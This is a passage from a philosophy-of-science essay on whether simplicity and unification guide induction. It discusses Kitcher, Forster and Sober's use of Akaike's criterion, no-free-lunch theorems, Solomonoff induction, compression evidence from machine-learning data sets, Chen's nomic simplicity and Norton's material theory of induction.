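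Counting facts is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted only independently acceptable statements, meaning roughly that a person could have good grounds for accepting one without having good grounds for accepting the other. Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that Friedman's definition excludes many ordinary explanations because they combine several independent laws.

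Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of facts. A student of Newtonian mechanics learns to list the forces on a body, put them into the equation "force equals mass times acceleration", and solve for the motion. The same pattern works for pendulums, cannonballs and planets. On Kitcher's account, an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies what we accept, the set that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they restrict what can be put into them. Otherwise the best pattern would be "God wants P to be true, and whatever God wants is true, so P is true", which can derive any conclusion.

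Neither account requires a unified world. On Friedman's account, the kinetic theory explains the gas laws even if biology and economics have nothing in common with physics. If most phenomena were independent of each other, there would be less to understand. But his account isn't purely about method either, since whether the gas laws follow from the behaviour of molecules depends on gases, not on how anyone studies them.

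In 1989 Kitcher argued that facts about causes derive from facts about explanation. On this view, a flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because the best unifying set of arguments runs in that direction, and unification has no separate causal order to match. Critics think this is backwards, since flagpoles cast shadows whether or not anyone organizes arguments about them. In *Unification as a Regulative Ideal* (1999), Kitcher defended a more modest view in reply to philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré, who hold that nature is disunified. He allowed that the world may be messy and recommended finding as much unity as it permits.

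These accounts describe what we gain when a unified explanation succeeds, but they give no reason to expect a unified hypothesis to do well on unseen data.

### Forster and Sober on prediction

*How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (Forster and Sober, 1994) tries to supply that reason using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

The result is about predictive accuracy, which is a property of a class of hypotheses. We fit the class to one data set by picking the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that gives the data the highest probability. We then calculate the logarithm of the probability that this hypothesis gives to a new data set from the same source. The class's predictive accuracy is the average of this logarithm over all the old and new data sets the source might produce.

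Nobody can calculate this average without knowing the source. Akaike showed that for large samples one can estimate it, without systematic error, by

log-likelihood of the best-fitting hypothesis − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters in the class. Statisticians usually multiply this by −2 and call it the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, so that lower values are better. Here a higher score is better.

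An example shows why the penalty is one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Suppose someone measures a quantity 25 times, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. On average, the squared distances of the measurements from the true value add up to 25, but those from their own mean add up to only 24, because the mean shifts towards their noise. When the same mean predicts 25 new measurements, the squared distances add up to 26 on average. For normal noise of variance 1, the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of squares, plus a constant. The mean therefore fits the old data better than the new data by an average of half of 26 − 24, or one unit, and each further parameter adds another unit.

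Unification matters here because it reduces k, the number of parameters. Suppose a researcher has data on several groups. A disunified class of models has separate parameters for each group, while in a unified class the groups share some. The unified class can never fit the old data better, but its penalty is smaller because it has fewer parameters. It gets the better Akaike score if sharing lowers the log-likelihood by less than the number of parameters it removes.

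### Two batches of wire

Suppose an engineer measures the strength of 25 pieces of wire from each of two batches. The noise again has variance 1, and the true mean strengths are 10.0 and 10.2. The engineer can estimate a separate mean for each batch or one shared mean for both. The unified hypothesis, that both batches have the same mean, is false.

With separate means, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1/25 = 0.04, not counting the unpredictable noise in each new measurement. The shared mean uses all 50 measurements, so noise contributes only 1/50 = 0.02. Its expected value is 10.1, which is 0.1 away from the true value for each batch, and that adds 0.01. The total is 0.03, so the false unified hypothesis predicts better. If the true values for the batches differ by d, the shared mean predicts better when d²/4 is below 0.02, or d is below about 0.28.

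As with the two pots of gas, the number of measurements determines which side wins:

| Measurements per batch | Error with separate means | Error with a shared mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 |

Akaike's score gets this right on average. With 25 measurements per batch, using separate means raises the log-likelihood of the old data by 0.75 on average, but the score subtracts 1 for the extra parameter. The shared mean is therefore ahead by 0.25, which exactly matches its real advantage in predicting 50 new measurements.

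So an engineer who finds that the shared mean predicts better should not conclude that the batches are the same. Akaike's score favours separate means if the two sample means differ by more than 0.4. It therefore favours the shared mean about 84% of the time if the batches are identical, and about 74% of the time if their true means differ by 0.2, so this result hardly helps the engineer tell the two cases apart. It does count against a large difference, because the score would favour the shared mean only about 2% of the time if the true means were a full unit apart.

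To tell whether the batches are the same, the engineer should check how closely precise estimates from each batch agree. With 10,000 measurements per batch, a true difference of 0.2 would be obvious. Newton's moon test used the same reasoning. The moon and falling stones gave separate estimates of one quantity, and they agreed.

Preferring the shared mean also can't mean preferring the more probable hypothesis class, at least when the classes are nested. "The batches have some mean strengths or other" is true whenever "the batches have equal mean strengths" is true, so it is at least as probable whatever the data are. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) calls this a general difficulty for Bayesian methods, which rank classes by probability. A Bayesian can compare "equal" with "unequal" instead, but Forster and Sober objected that this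 addresses a different question, because scientists prefer the smaller class to the larger one that includes it. For the wire, I think both questions are legitimate. Someone investigating the factory wants to know whether the batches are equal, which isn't necessary for predicting the strength of the next piece.

### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober's puzzle about classes defined after seeing the data is a serious problem for their own proposal. Suppose the sample means are 10.05 and 10.25. The shared mean beats separate means by 0.75, since separate means improve the log-likelihood by 0.25 but add one unit of penalty. But the engineer could then define a class containing only the hypothesis that the means are exactly 10.05 and 10.25. This class has no adjustable parameters and so no penalty, and it beats the shared mean by 1.25, even though it makes the same predictions as the separate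 means. If classes can be defined this way, the best-fitting hypothesis always wins and the penalty for complexity has no effect.

Forster and Sober replied by distinguishing two kinds of bias. Suppose a kitchen scale reads 7 kilograms, and you toss a coin and add 10 kilograms for heads or subtract 10 for tails. This procedure is right on average, so it is statistically unbiased. But if the coin lands heads, you know that 17 kilograms is too high. They called such an estimate epistemically biased. They argued from a theorem about the errors in Akaike's method that the score of the specially built class is too high in the same way.

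The argument left many readers unconvinced. Larski, in a thesis on model selection, quotes the philosopher I. A. Kieseppä, who in 1997 called it "a clever argument" but not rigorous enough to evaluate. Larski agrees that the score looks too high but denies that this follows from the theorem.

Fatollahi and Alishahi have a different objection, which I find more persuasive. Forster and Sober's reply relies on the suspicious class having few parameters and lying close to the data. But a theory might have predicted means of 10.05 and 10.25 before anyone measured the wire. The class based on that prediction would have the same two features, yet its success would be impressive.

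Their own solution is to ask what the researcher would have done with different data. The engineer, who built the class from the sample means, would have built a different class if the sample means had been different. If we repeat that procedure, the score is too high on average, by two units in the wire example, one for each mean that the engineer secretly fitted. The theorist would have made the same prediction whatever the data were, so Akaike's result applies to that prediction as usual.

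They also ran simulations with cubic curves, which have four parameters. When they built a one-curve class from each data set, its score was too high by almost exactly 4 on average. They then fixed one curve in advance and looked only at the data sets in which it came close to the best-fitting cubic. The fixed curve's score was too high by only about 0.43, while its average lead over the full cubic class was about 3.2, so most of that lead was real.

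Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that every candidate class needs a positive reason for inclusion that doesn't come from the current data. Writing the list in advance isn't enough. Before measuring anything, the engineer could list every pair of means from 9 to 11 in steps of 0.01 and treat each of the 40,401 pairs as a class with no parameters. One of them would almost certainly lie very close to the sample means and be selected. Akaike's criterion doesn't penalize the length of the list, although structural risk minimization does.

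This reply preserves the criterion but makes it less independent, because the reasons for including a class usually come from what people already know about the subject. Still, a reason to consider a hypothesis is much weaker than a reason to believe it. The engineer can include the shared mean because the batches came from the same machine, without being confident that their means are equal.

### What the criterion does not show

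André Kukla raised a related objection in 1995. Fixing one of a parabola's three parameters at an arbitrary value leaves a class of curves with two adjustable parameters, just like the class of straight lines. The value can be chosen so that both classes fit the data equally well. They then get the same Akaike score, although scientists would prefer the straight lines. Forster conceded that the straight lines should do better. He answered that, under an assumption about how noise affects the fitted curves, a parabola class picked at random from these rivals predicts worse on average than the straight lines.

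In the wire example, "The second batch is exactly 0.3 stronger than the first" leaves one adjustable parameter, just as "the batches are equal" does. When the true means are 0.2 apart, its expected squared error is 0.0225, compared with 0.03 for the shared mean. Any fixed difference between 0 and 0.4 would beat equality here, while a negative difference or one above 0.4 would do worse, so someone who picked a difference at random from a wide range would probably do worse than equality. But Akaike's criterion penalizes only the number of adjustable parameters, so the engineer needs some other reason to try a difference of zero first.

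Kieseppä argued more generally that Akaike's theorem justifies particular choices under particular conditions. He gave some examples where it holds and others where it fails.

Sample size is one condition that matters in practice. Larski discusses a data set of 13 cement samples, used to predict the cement's heat output from four ingredients. Akaike's criterion selects a class that uses three of the ingredients, while a version corrected for small samples selects one that uses only two. Without the correction, the class that uses all four scores about 2 units worse than the selected class on the usual scale. With the correction, it scores about 10.5 units worse.

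Even when the score is right on average, it can be too noisy to help much. If the engineer with 25 measurements per batch uses Akaike's criterion each time to choose between a shared mean and separate means, the expected squared error is about 0.039, compared with 0.040 for always using separate means and 0.030 for always sharing. The engineer gets very little of the benefit of sharing because the criterion wrongly favors separate means in about a quarter of the samples.

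More data do not make Akaike's criterion a reliable test for unity either. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, which defends a rival method, objects that the criterion can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not settle on the right answer even with unlimited data. If the two batches are identical, the criterion selects separate means about 16% of the time, however many pieces the engineer measures. A defender of Forster and Sober can reply that this hardly matters for prediction, because with a lot of data the two separate means will be almost equal. I think that is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the criterion detects whether the world is unified.

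Forster and Sober had hoped to explain some famous choices between theories in this way. In Copernicus's astronomy, the Earth's motion accounts for part of the apparent motion of every planet, while Ptolemy's accounts for that part with separate parameters for each planet. The Earth's motion therefore looks like a shared mean. But Sterkenburg reports a consensus that the way Akaike's criterion works does not help to reconstruct the preference for Copernicus over Ptolemy. To apply the criterion, one would have to specify which parameters each system leaves adjustable and how the errors in the old observations were distributed. The astronomers choosing between the systems were also arguing about whether the Earth moves.

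## Simplicity and unity as facts about the world

A person who holds the ontological reading can agree that regularization and Akaike's criterion are sensible policies even if the world is not simple, but will still want to know why these policies work so often. People who prefer simple hypotheses keep making good predictions about planets, speech and photographs, and luck seems a poor explanation. On the ontological reading, they succeed because their preference matches the way the world is. The argument for this begins with a theorem about how well learners would predict if the world had nothing for this preference to match.

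### No free lunch

Three points, A, B and C, can each be labelled yes or no, which gives eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A and B are both yes, two labellings remain, one with yes for C and one with no, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for the other three pairs of labels. Every rule, whether it repeats the label of B or reverses it, is therefore right in four of the eight labellings and wrong in four.

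Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that this holds for problems of any size. If we average over all ways of labelling the points, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right.

This average treats all labellings as equally likely, and so assumes that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that even after a million 1s in a row, the learner would still have to give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. The theorem therefore describes a world without usable patterns. In that world, a learner would get at least 18 of 20 unseen labels right about once in 5,000 attempts. Actual learners routinely do that well on many kinds of problem, so the possible labellings of those problems are not all equally likely.

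It follows that a successful learner's bias matches something in its problems, but that something need not be simplicity. For example, the rule "reverse the label of B" succeeds wherever B and C differ, just as "repeat the label of B" succeeds wherever they agree. To infer from learners' wide success that the world is simple, one also has to show that the successful learners prefer simple hypotheses, using a definition of "simple" chosen without checking which learners succeeded. Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known candidate for such a definition. Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who proposed it independently in the 1960s, used it in a theory of prediction published in 1964.

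### Solomonoff's prior

A prior is the probability a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior is based on writing a program for a general-purpose computer by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so a program 10 bits shorter than another is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. The prior probability of a sequence of data is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with that sequence.

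To predict the next symbol, the learner discards every program whose output contradicts the data and adds up the weights of the rest. If only two programs were left, a 20-bit program that outputs 1 next and a 30-bit program that outputs 0 next, the learner would give 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

Suppose a computable method predicts the data well and has a weight of 2^−100 in the prior. Solomonoff's predictor then gives every sequence at least 2^−100 times the probability that this method gives it, because the method's contribution is one term in the sum. If we measure loss as −log₂ of the probability given to the observed sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds the method's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.0001 bits per observation. This looks like a free lunch, because a single predictor does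 almost as well as any computable method in any domain.

But the guarantee does not depend on simplicity, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof needs only that every computable method has some positive weight. A method with a weight of 2^−100 would bring the same guarantee if it had that weight for a reason other than its length. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that, for any computable way of assigning positive weights, Solomonoff's recipe would produce the same predictor on a suitably chosen computer.

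Such priors must give tiny weights to nearly all long programs, which makes them look like a preference for simplicity. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a weight of 0.001 or above, and only finitely many programs have any given length. But the designer can still give the largest weight to any particular long program.

Sterkenburg (2016) concluded that the prior assumes effectiveness, meaning that some computable process generates the data. This is a claim about the world, but a much weaker one than the claim that the world is simple, because a computer could also print a list of a billion unrelated facts.

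The guarantee also applies to a predictor that nobody can run, because no computer can calculate the prior exactly. There is no general way to find out which programs will go on to produce output and which will run forever without producing any. An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that a cleverer design can't avoid the problem. For any computable predictor, a computer can generate a sequence in which each new symbol is one that the predictor has just given a probability of at most 50%. The predictor never learns this sequence. The sequence doesn't have to be complicated, since the program that generates it is just the predictor's own program with a few extra lines. So even if short programs generated everything in the world, no learner that runs on a computer could succeed everywhere.

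### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of computer or, equivalently, of programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence, since switching languages changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a translator. If c is 10,000 bits and the shortest program for a data set is ten million bits long, switching languages changes its length by at most 0.1%.

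The constant matters much more when the hypotheses are short and data are limited. Suppose Goodman's two hypotheses about emeralds have these lengths:

| Language | "Green" | "Grue" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 30 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "green" |
| B | 35 bits | 15 bits | about 1,000,000 to 1 for "grue" |

A constant of 15 bits is enough to allow this reversal, because no length changes by more than that, and translators between real languages are far longer. Observations before 2050 don't help either, because both hypotheses predict green emeralds until then and the odds don't change. Other pairs of hypotheses disagree sooner, so evidence can favor one of them. If each observation doubled the odds of the better hypothesis, a user of language B who began with odds of a million to one against it would need about 20 observations to reach even odds.

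Sterkenburg explains that it matters whether the languages or the data are chosen first. If someone fixes two languages and then lets the data grow, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if the data are already fixed, someone can choose two languages that make the difference as large as they like.

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory usually answer that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can replace the prior. Neth (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two answers conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. Sterkenburg adds that with a suitable choice of language, any computable method counts as an approximation, so the advice to approximate the prior rules out very little.

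A defender of the ontological reading could instead specify a language, such as one with short names for the quantities physicists measure, and claim that the world is simple in that language. That claim would be definite and would need evidence.

### Measuring the complexity of data

Goldblum and colleagues looked for such evidence in machine learning data sets. Nobody can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a file, but the size of a compressed copy plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. They used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to compress Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech.

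| Data set | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

At most one in 2^99 random files can shrink by 100 bits or more, and these files shrank by billions of bits. The probability that uniformly random data would compress this much is below 10^−1,000,000,000. The shuffled versions show that much of the saving comes from the order of the data.

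Since bzip2 is not a learner, this evidence does not depend on the success of machine learning. But it only rules out a world of pure noise, and data can be far from random without being simple. 8.36 GB is still a very long description, and the recordings compress to a size only 14% smaller than their shuffled version.

A classifier also needs a pattern that connects inputs to labels. Goldblum and colleagues measured this by using trained networks to compress the labels. Suppose two people have the same photographs and one wants to send the other the labels. The sender can transmit a compressed network, then encode each label using the probability the network gives it. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, encoding that label takes about 0.15 bits, whereas naming one of ten classes without the network takes about 3.3 bits. The whole message is short only if a network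 with a short description predicts the labels well.

They tried this on tables of data from OpenML, a public repository, using small networks with two hidden layers. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, using nine-layer convolutional networks. To keep the networks' descriptions short, they let between 250 and 5,000 adjustable numbers determine all the weights. For most of the tables and both photograph collections, the message was much shorter than a direct list of the labels, which would almost certainly be impossible if the labels were random.

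Another experiment bears on unity. Convolutional networks suit photographs because they look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about matters such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, put each column into one pixel of an image, and trained convolutional networks on the results. The columns of a table have no natural neighbours, but the networks still predicted well. The paper explains most of this with a bound on how far the true error can exceed the training error:

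√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the network's description in bits, n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted failure probability. With 10,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 19 percentage points. It is useful only if some network with a short description fits the data, and the experiments suggest that this is true of tables as well as photographs.

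This is some evidence that very different domains share a structure that one kind of learner can use. The paper also notes that transformers, a single type of network, now handle images, text and speech, which once required separate systems. But people collect data sets where they expect to find patterns, so the data sets are not a random sample of the world, and engineers keep the networks that turn out to be widely useful. Goldblum and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure their findings hold for all data.

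They also tested whether language models assign higher probability to simpler sequences. To test GPT-3, they generated number sequences from formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. But GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so this pattern may come from the text as much as from the network.

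To separate the two, they had untrained and trained versions of GPT-2 each generate 100,000 100-bit sequences. This time they measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
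| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The paper concludes that even untrained networks are biased toward simplicity. With so many sequences, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but it is only about 0.4%. On this measure, almost all of the bias comes from training. The measure is crude, since it detects only exact repetition. The alternating sequence 0101...01 has a complexity of 2, but flipping its last bit raises that to 99. The GPT-2 results therefore give little support to the idea that networks and the world became biased toward simplicity independently.

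### Why physics might make learning possible

Data can have a short description and still be hard to learn. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a learner that sees only a stretch of the digits will find no pattern in them. A simple world can therefore explain the success of machine learning only if its simplicity is of a kind that learners can find.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that this kind of simplicity comes from physics. They start by noting that there are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions of n yes-or-no variables, so a typical one takes at least 2^n bits to describe. If n is above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe. A photograph has far more than 260 pixels, but networks with a modest number of parameters can classify it.

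They answer that the functions people care about are far from typical. In physics, an arrangement's energy determines its probability, and the formula for that energy is usually a low-degree polynomial. Things also interact mainly with their neighbours, and the same laws hold everywhere.

These facts reduce how many numbers must be learned to predict the energy of a row of 260 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. A complete table of energies would need 2^260 entries, or about 10^78. If the energy depends only on single magnets and on pairs, 33,931 numbers are enough. If only neighbouring magnets interact, 520 are enough. If all the magnets also follow one rule, and all the neighbouring pairs follow another, three are enough.

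The argument also suggests how the ontological reading could explain unity. Locality and symmetry hold throughout physics, so a learner that exploits them could do well in many domains. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick add that natural processes often work in stages, and that a network with many layers can retrace those stages.

However, a simple formula for the energy of atoms does not imply a simple rule for telling dogs from cats in a photograph. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, read the argument as showing that the functions we care about are a tiny part of all possible functions. They think the more important question is how networks find the functions that recognize a dog from pixels. Learning the three numbers for the magnets is easy only for someone who already knows to look for neighbours and symmetry.

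### Chen's principle of nomic simplicity

In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2022) defends a preference for simplicity without relying on machine learning. Chen asks how anyone can know the laws of nature, given that all the evidence people will ever gather is compatible with many different laws. Standard electrodynamics, for example, has charged particles, an electromagnetic field and a few short equations. A rival theory replaces the field with an enormous extra law that specifies the value the field would have had at every place and time, and the particles move just as they would if the field existed. Every experiment will agree with both theories. Chen holds that we are justified in accepting the standard theory because its laws are simpler.

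He generalizes this into a principle of nomic simplicity ("nomic" means "about laws"): "Other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws." He says "laws" rather than "true" because, as with the two batches of wire, a broader hypothesis is at least as probable as a simpler one nested inside it. A theory that allows a few arbitrary spacetimes in addition to those Einstein's equation allows is more complicated, but it cannot be less likely to be true. Einstein's equation can still be more likely to be a law, because not every truth is a law.

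Some philosophers think that laws are simple by definition. David Lewis defines the laws as the summary of everything that happens that best combines simplicity with informativeness. Chen replies that we observe only a small part of what happens. Lewis's definition doesn't ensure that the rest has a short summary, so his followers need the principle as much as anyone else.

The principle does not require nature to look simple or uniform. Chen illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set. Start with 0, then repeatedly square the result and add a fixed number c. If the results stay within limits, c belongs to the set. When c is −1, they alternate between 0 and −1, so −1 belongs. When c is 1, they are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit, so 1 does not. Testing every point of a plane this way produces an endlessly intricate pattern that never repeats exactly at a smaller scale. If matter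 were arranged in this pattern, the inhabitants could discover the rule from one part and use it to work out the rest. Their world would be unified because one law covered every region, even though the regions differed.

In *Laws of Physics* (2023), Chen states that nothing more basic justifies the principle. He argues that if we are justified in preferring standard electrodynamics to its rival, and only simplicity separates them, then simplicity must be a guide to what the laws are. Induction needs a starting point, and he thinks this one works better than the traditional principle that nature is uniform, because the same simple laws can hold in places as different as the core of the sun and the surface of the Earth.

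This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know the laws of nature from the data alone, but it does not show that simplicity is the only starting point. In *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, Abrahão and Arroyo (2023) use the example of quantum physics to argue that simplicity cannot be the sole criterion, and Chen himself allows other virtues, such as informativeness, to count. Chen's argument also does not apply to someone who follows Kelly in working with the simplest theory that fits without thinking it more probable, though that person would have to give up the claim to know the laws.

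The principle also concerns fundamental laws, which are only distantly related to the labels in a data set. For example, the rule for the Mandelbrot set is very short, but a learner given only scattered points near its edge, each labeled "in" or "out", could need an enormous number of them to predict the next label.

### Whether a simple world explains success

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, consider whether large neural networks predict well because the world is simple. They call this the "flat-footed" view and find such a sweeping assumption hard to believe. They also object that it gets the direction of explanation wrong. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what we wanted to explain. If our only reason to call the world simple is that learners succeed in it, calling it simple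 adds little to the observation that they succeed.

Chen's principle does not answer this objection, because it concerns what people ought to believe. Even if everyone ought to expect simple laws, that does not explain why a classifier labels photographs correctly.

A better reply is that we often infer a cause from the effect it explains. A plumber may infer a leaking pipe from a damp patch on the ceiling, and the leak explains the patch even if the patch is the only evidence so far. This is a good explanation because a leak has other consequences that the plumber can check. For example, the water meter should keep turning when all the taps are off. "The world is simple" explains learners' success in the same way only if it has consequences that we can check without measuring that success.

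Some of the evidence meets this condition. The bzip2 results do not depend on any learner, although they show only that the data are not random. Physicists had good evidence for locality and symmetry long before anyone trained a large neural network. Locality and symmetry do more to explain success because they imply that a learner built to exploit them should do worse where they are missing. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding of this general kind. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

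The reply is stronger the more specific it is. Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every photograph in CIFAR-10 in the same arbitrary way. Describing the rearrangement takes fewer than 9,000 bits, so the shortest rule connecting the photographs to their labels becomes at most slightly longer. But pixels that were neighbours are now scattered across the image. A network that treats all pixels alike at the start of training should learn as well as before, while a convolutional network should do worse. The accuracy the convolutional network lost would then have depended on the specific fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to belong together. The general claim that the data have a short description would not explain that accuracy.

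## Simplicity as a stand-in for local facts

Convolutional networks may classify photographs well because neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. On the local-facts reading, simplicity adds nothing to this explanation, because "simple" is only shorthand for facts of this kind.

Norton's first example in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* is a line of bird footprints on a beach, left and right in turn. Anyone who sees it concludes that one bird walked there, not that two one-legged birds hopped along in step. One bird is also the simpler hypothesis. Further along, many tracks criss-cross the sand. Most people would conclude that a flock made them, although a single bird could have done so by flying from spot to spot. People reach both conclusions because they know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. A mechanical preference for fewer birds gives the right answer only in the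 first case.

### Norton's material theory of induction

Norton makes this a general claim in *The Material Theory of Induction*, the book that contains that chapter. Facts about a domain determine which inferences from data are good ones, and no rule of inference works in every domain. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* he adds that nobody can combine these facts into one universal system. An earlier paper of his had already drawn the practical consequence that we should make an inference safer by learning more about the domain.

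Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, explains how Norton's theory is meant to avoid an endless regress in which whatever justifies a rule of inference needs its own justification. Norton stops the regress at facts, which do not need justification as beliefs and rules do. But a person has to know a fact to use it, and people usually learn such facts by induction. A fact that nobody knows could make an inference sound without helping anyone choose it. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to answer scepticism about all induction, but it matters less to an experimenter who already knows a good deal about gases and can check that knowledge separately.

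Norton tests the theory on curve-fitting, where the preference for simple hypotheses looks most like a general rule. He finds that this preference relies on facts about errors, the scale of measurement, and the order in which scientists try families of curves.

The usual curve-fitting methods assume that the data are a true curve plus noise. Norton gives a case where this is false. He fits the curve 1/(log x − a) to the density of primes among the whole numbers up to x, for various values of x between 10 and 100. At x = 10, for example, the density is 0.4, because four of the first ten numbers are prime. The best value of a is 0.41. The densities are exact, so all the error is in the curve, and the usual reason for distrusting a closer fit, that it may be fitting noise, does not apply.

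Errors also matter less if a prediction only has to be roughly right and stays within the range of the data. In the pot of gas example, the bumpy curve stays within 0.39 of the straight line from temperature 1 to temperature 3, but at temperature 4 they are 6 apart. An engineer with plenty of readings can use almost any smooth family of curves to fill the gaps between them, but needs to know how gases behave to predict beyond the last reading.

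The choice of scale depends on facts too. Suppose a signal weakens with distance. If a medium absorbs it, each further metre removes the same fraction, so the logarithm of the intensity falls in a straight line with distance. If the signal spreads out through empty space, its intensity falls as the inverse square of the distance, and the graph is straight only if distance is on a logarithmic scale as well. A physicist who knows which process is at work therefore knows which scales should give a straight line. On the wrong scale, the true curve may not be a polynomial, in which case moving from straight lines to quadratics and cubics will never match it exactly.

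### Comets and tides

The order in which scientists try curves looks most like a rule of simplicity, since they usually start with the fewest parameters. Norton answers with the example of nineteenth-century astronomers, who fitted a new comet's orbit by trying a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola. Gravitation theory limited them to these shapes, and they knew that most comets have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from a parabola near the sun.

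Simplicity alone does not explain why astronomers started with parabolas when fitting the orbits of comets. A defender of simplicity can point out that a parabola has one parameter fewer than an ellipse, because its eccentricity (the number that measures how elongated an orbit is) is always exactly 1. But a circle has even fewer parameters, because its eccentricity is always 0 and it has no single point closest to the sun. Astronomers knew that comets do not move in circles, so they did not start with them.

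Tides are a clearer case. Mathematicians can represent any ordinary repeating pattern as a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Norton found no serious attempt to predict tides this way. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed using waves whose periods come from the motions of the earth, moon and sun. The main lunar wave repeats about every 12 hours and 25 minutes and the main solar wave every 12 hours. They move in and out of step over about 14.8 days, which is why very high tides alternate with more modest ones.

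The American agency that publishes tide tables uses a standard set of 37 waves, and difficult harbours such as Anchorage need more than a hundred. The waves work because each stands for a known process, such as the moon's changing distance or the flow of water through a shallow bay, even though the set is not simple.

Norton treats Akaike's criterion in the same way. Akaike derived its penalty of one unit per parameter from assumptions about the source of the data. He did not assume that nature is simple, although the penalty looks like a reward for simplicity. According to Norton, the most important assumption is that the true distribution belongs to the class being tested. The two batches of wire show that the criterion can work without this assumption, since the score of the shared mean was right on average even though the batches differed.

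But the right penalty for a parameter did depend on how noisy wire-testing is. If the engineer took the variance to be 1 when it was really 4, each parameter would inflate the log-likelihood by four units on average, and a penalty of one would be much too small. This dependence supports Norton's general view better than the assumption he emphasizes.

### Sober on evolutionary trees

Norton builds on Sober, who reached his view by studying biology. His *Reconstructing the Past* is about how biologists work out which species are most closely related. One common method, also called parsimony, chooses the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. If two species share an unusual trait, a tree on which they inherited it from a common ancestor needs one change, while a tree on which each evolved it separately needs two.

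Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that parsimony can fail however much data a biologist has. Suppose that of four species, A is most closely related to B, and C to D. The tree has five branches, one leading to each species and one connecting the two pairs. Every trait has two possible forms and some probability of changing along each branch. A trait supports a pairing if the two members of each pair share the same form and the pairs differ. With four species, parsimony picks the pairing that the most traits support.

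| Probability of change on a branch | Traits supporting A with B (true) | Traits supporting A with C | Traits supporting A with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all five branches | 8.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 40% on the branches to A and C, 10% on the others | 6.8% | 12.4% | 5.2% |

In the first row, parsimony finds the right tree if there are enough traits. In the second, A and C evolve so fast that they often arrive at the same form by coincidence, and adding traits only makes the wrong tree look better supported. Counting changes is equally simple in both cases, but its reliability depends on how evenly the species evolved, which biologists have to find out by studying them.

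### Laws and kinds that hold only locally

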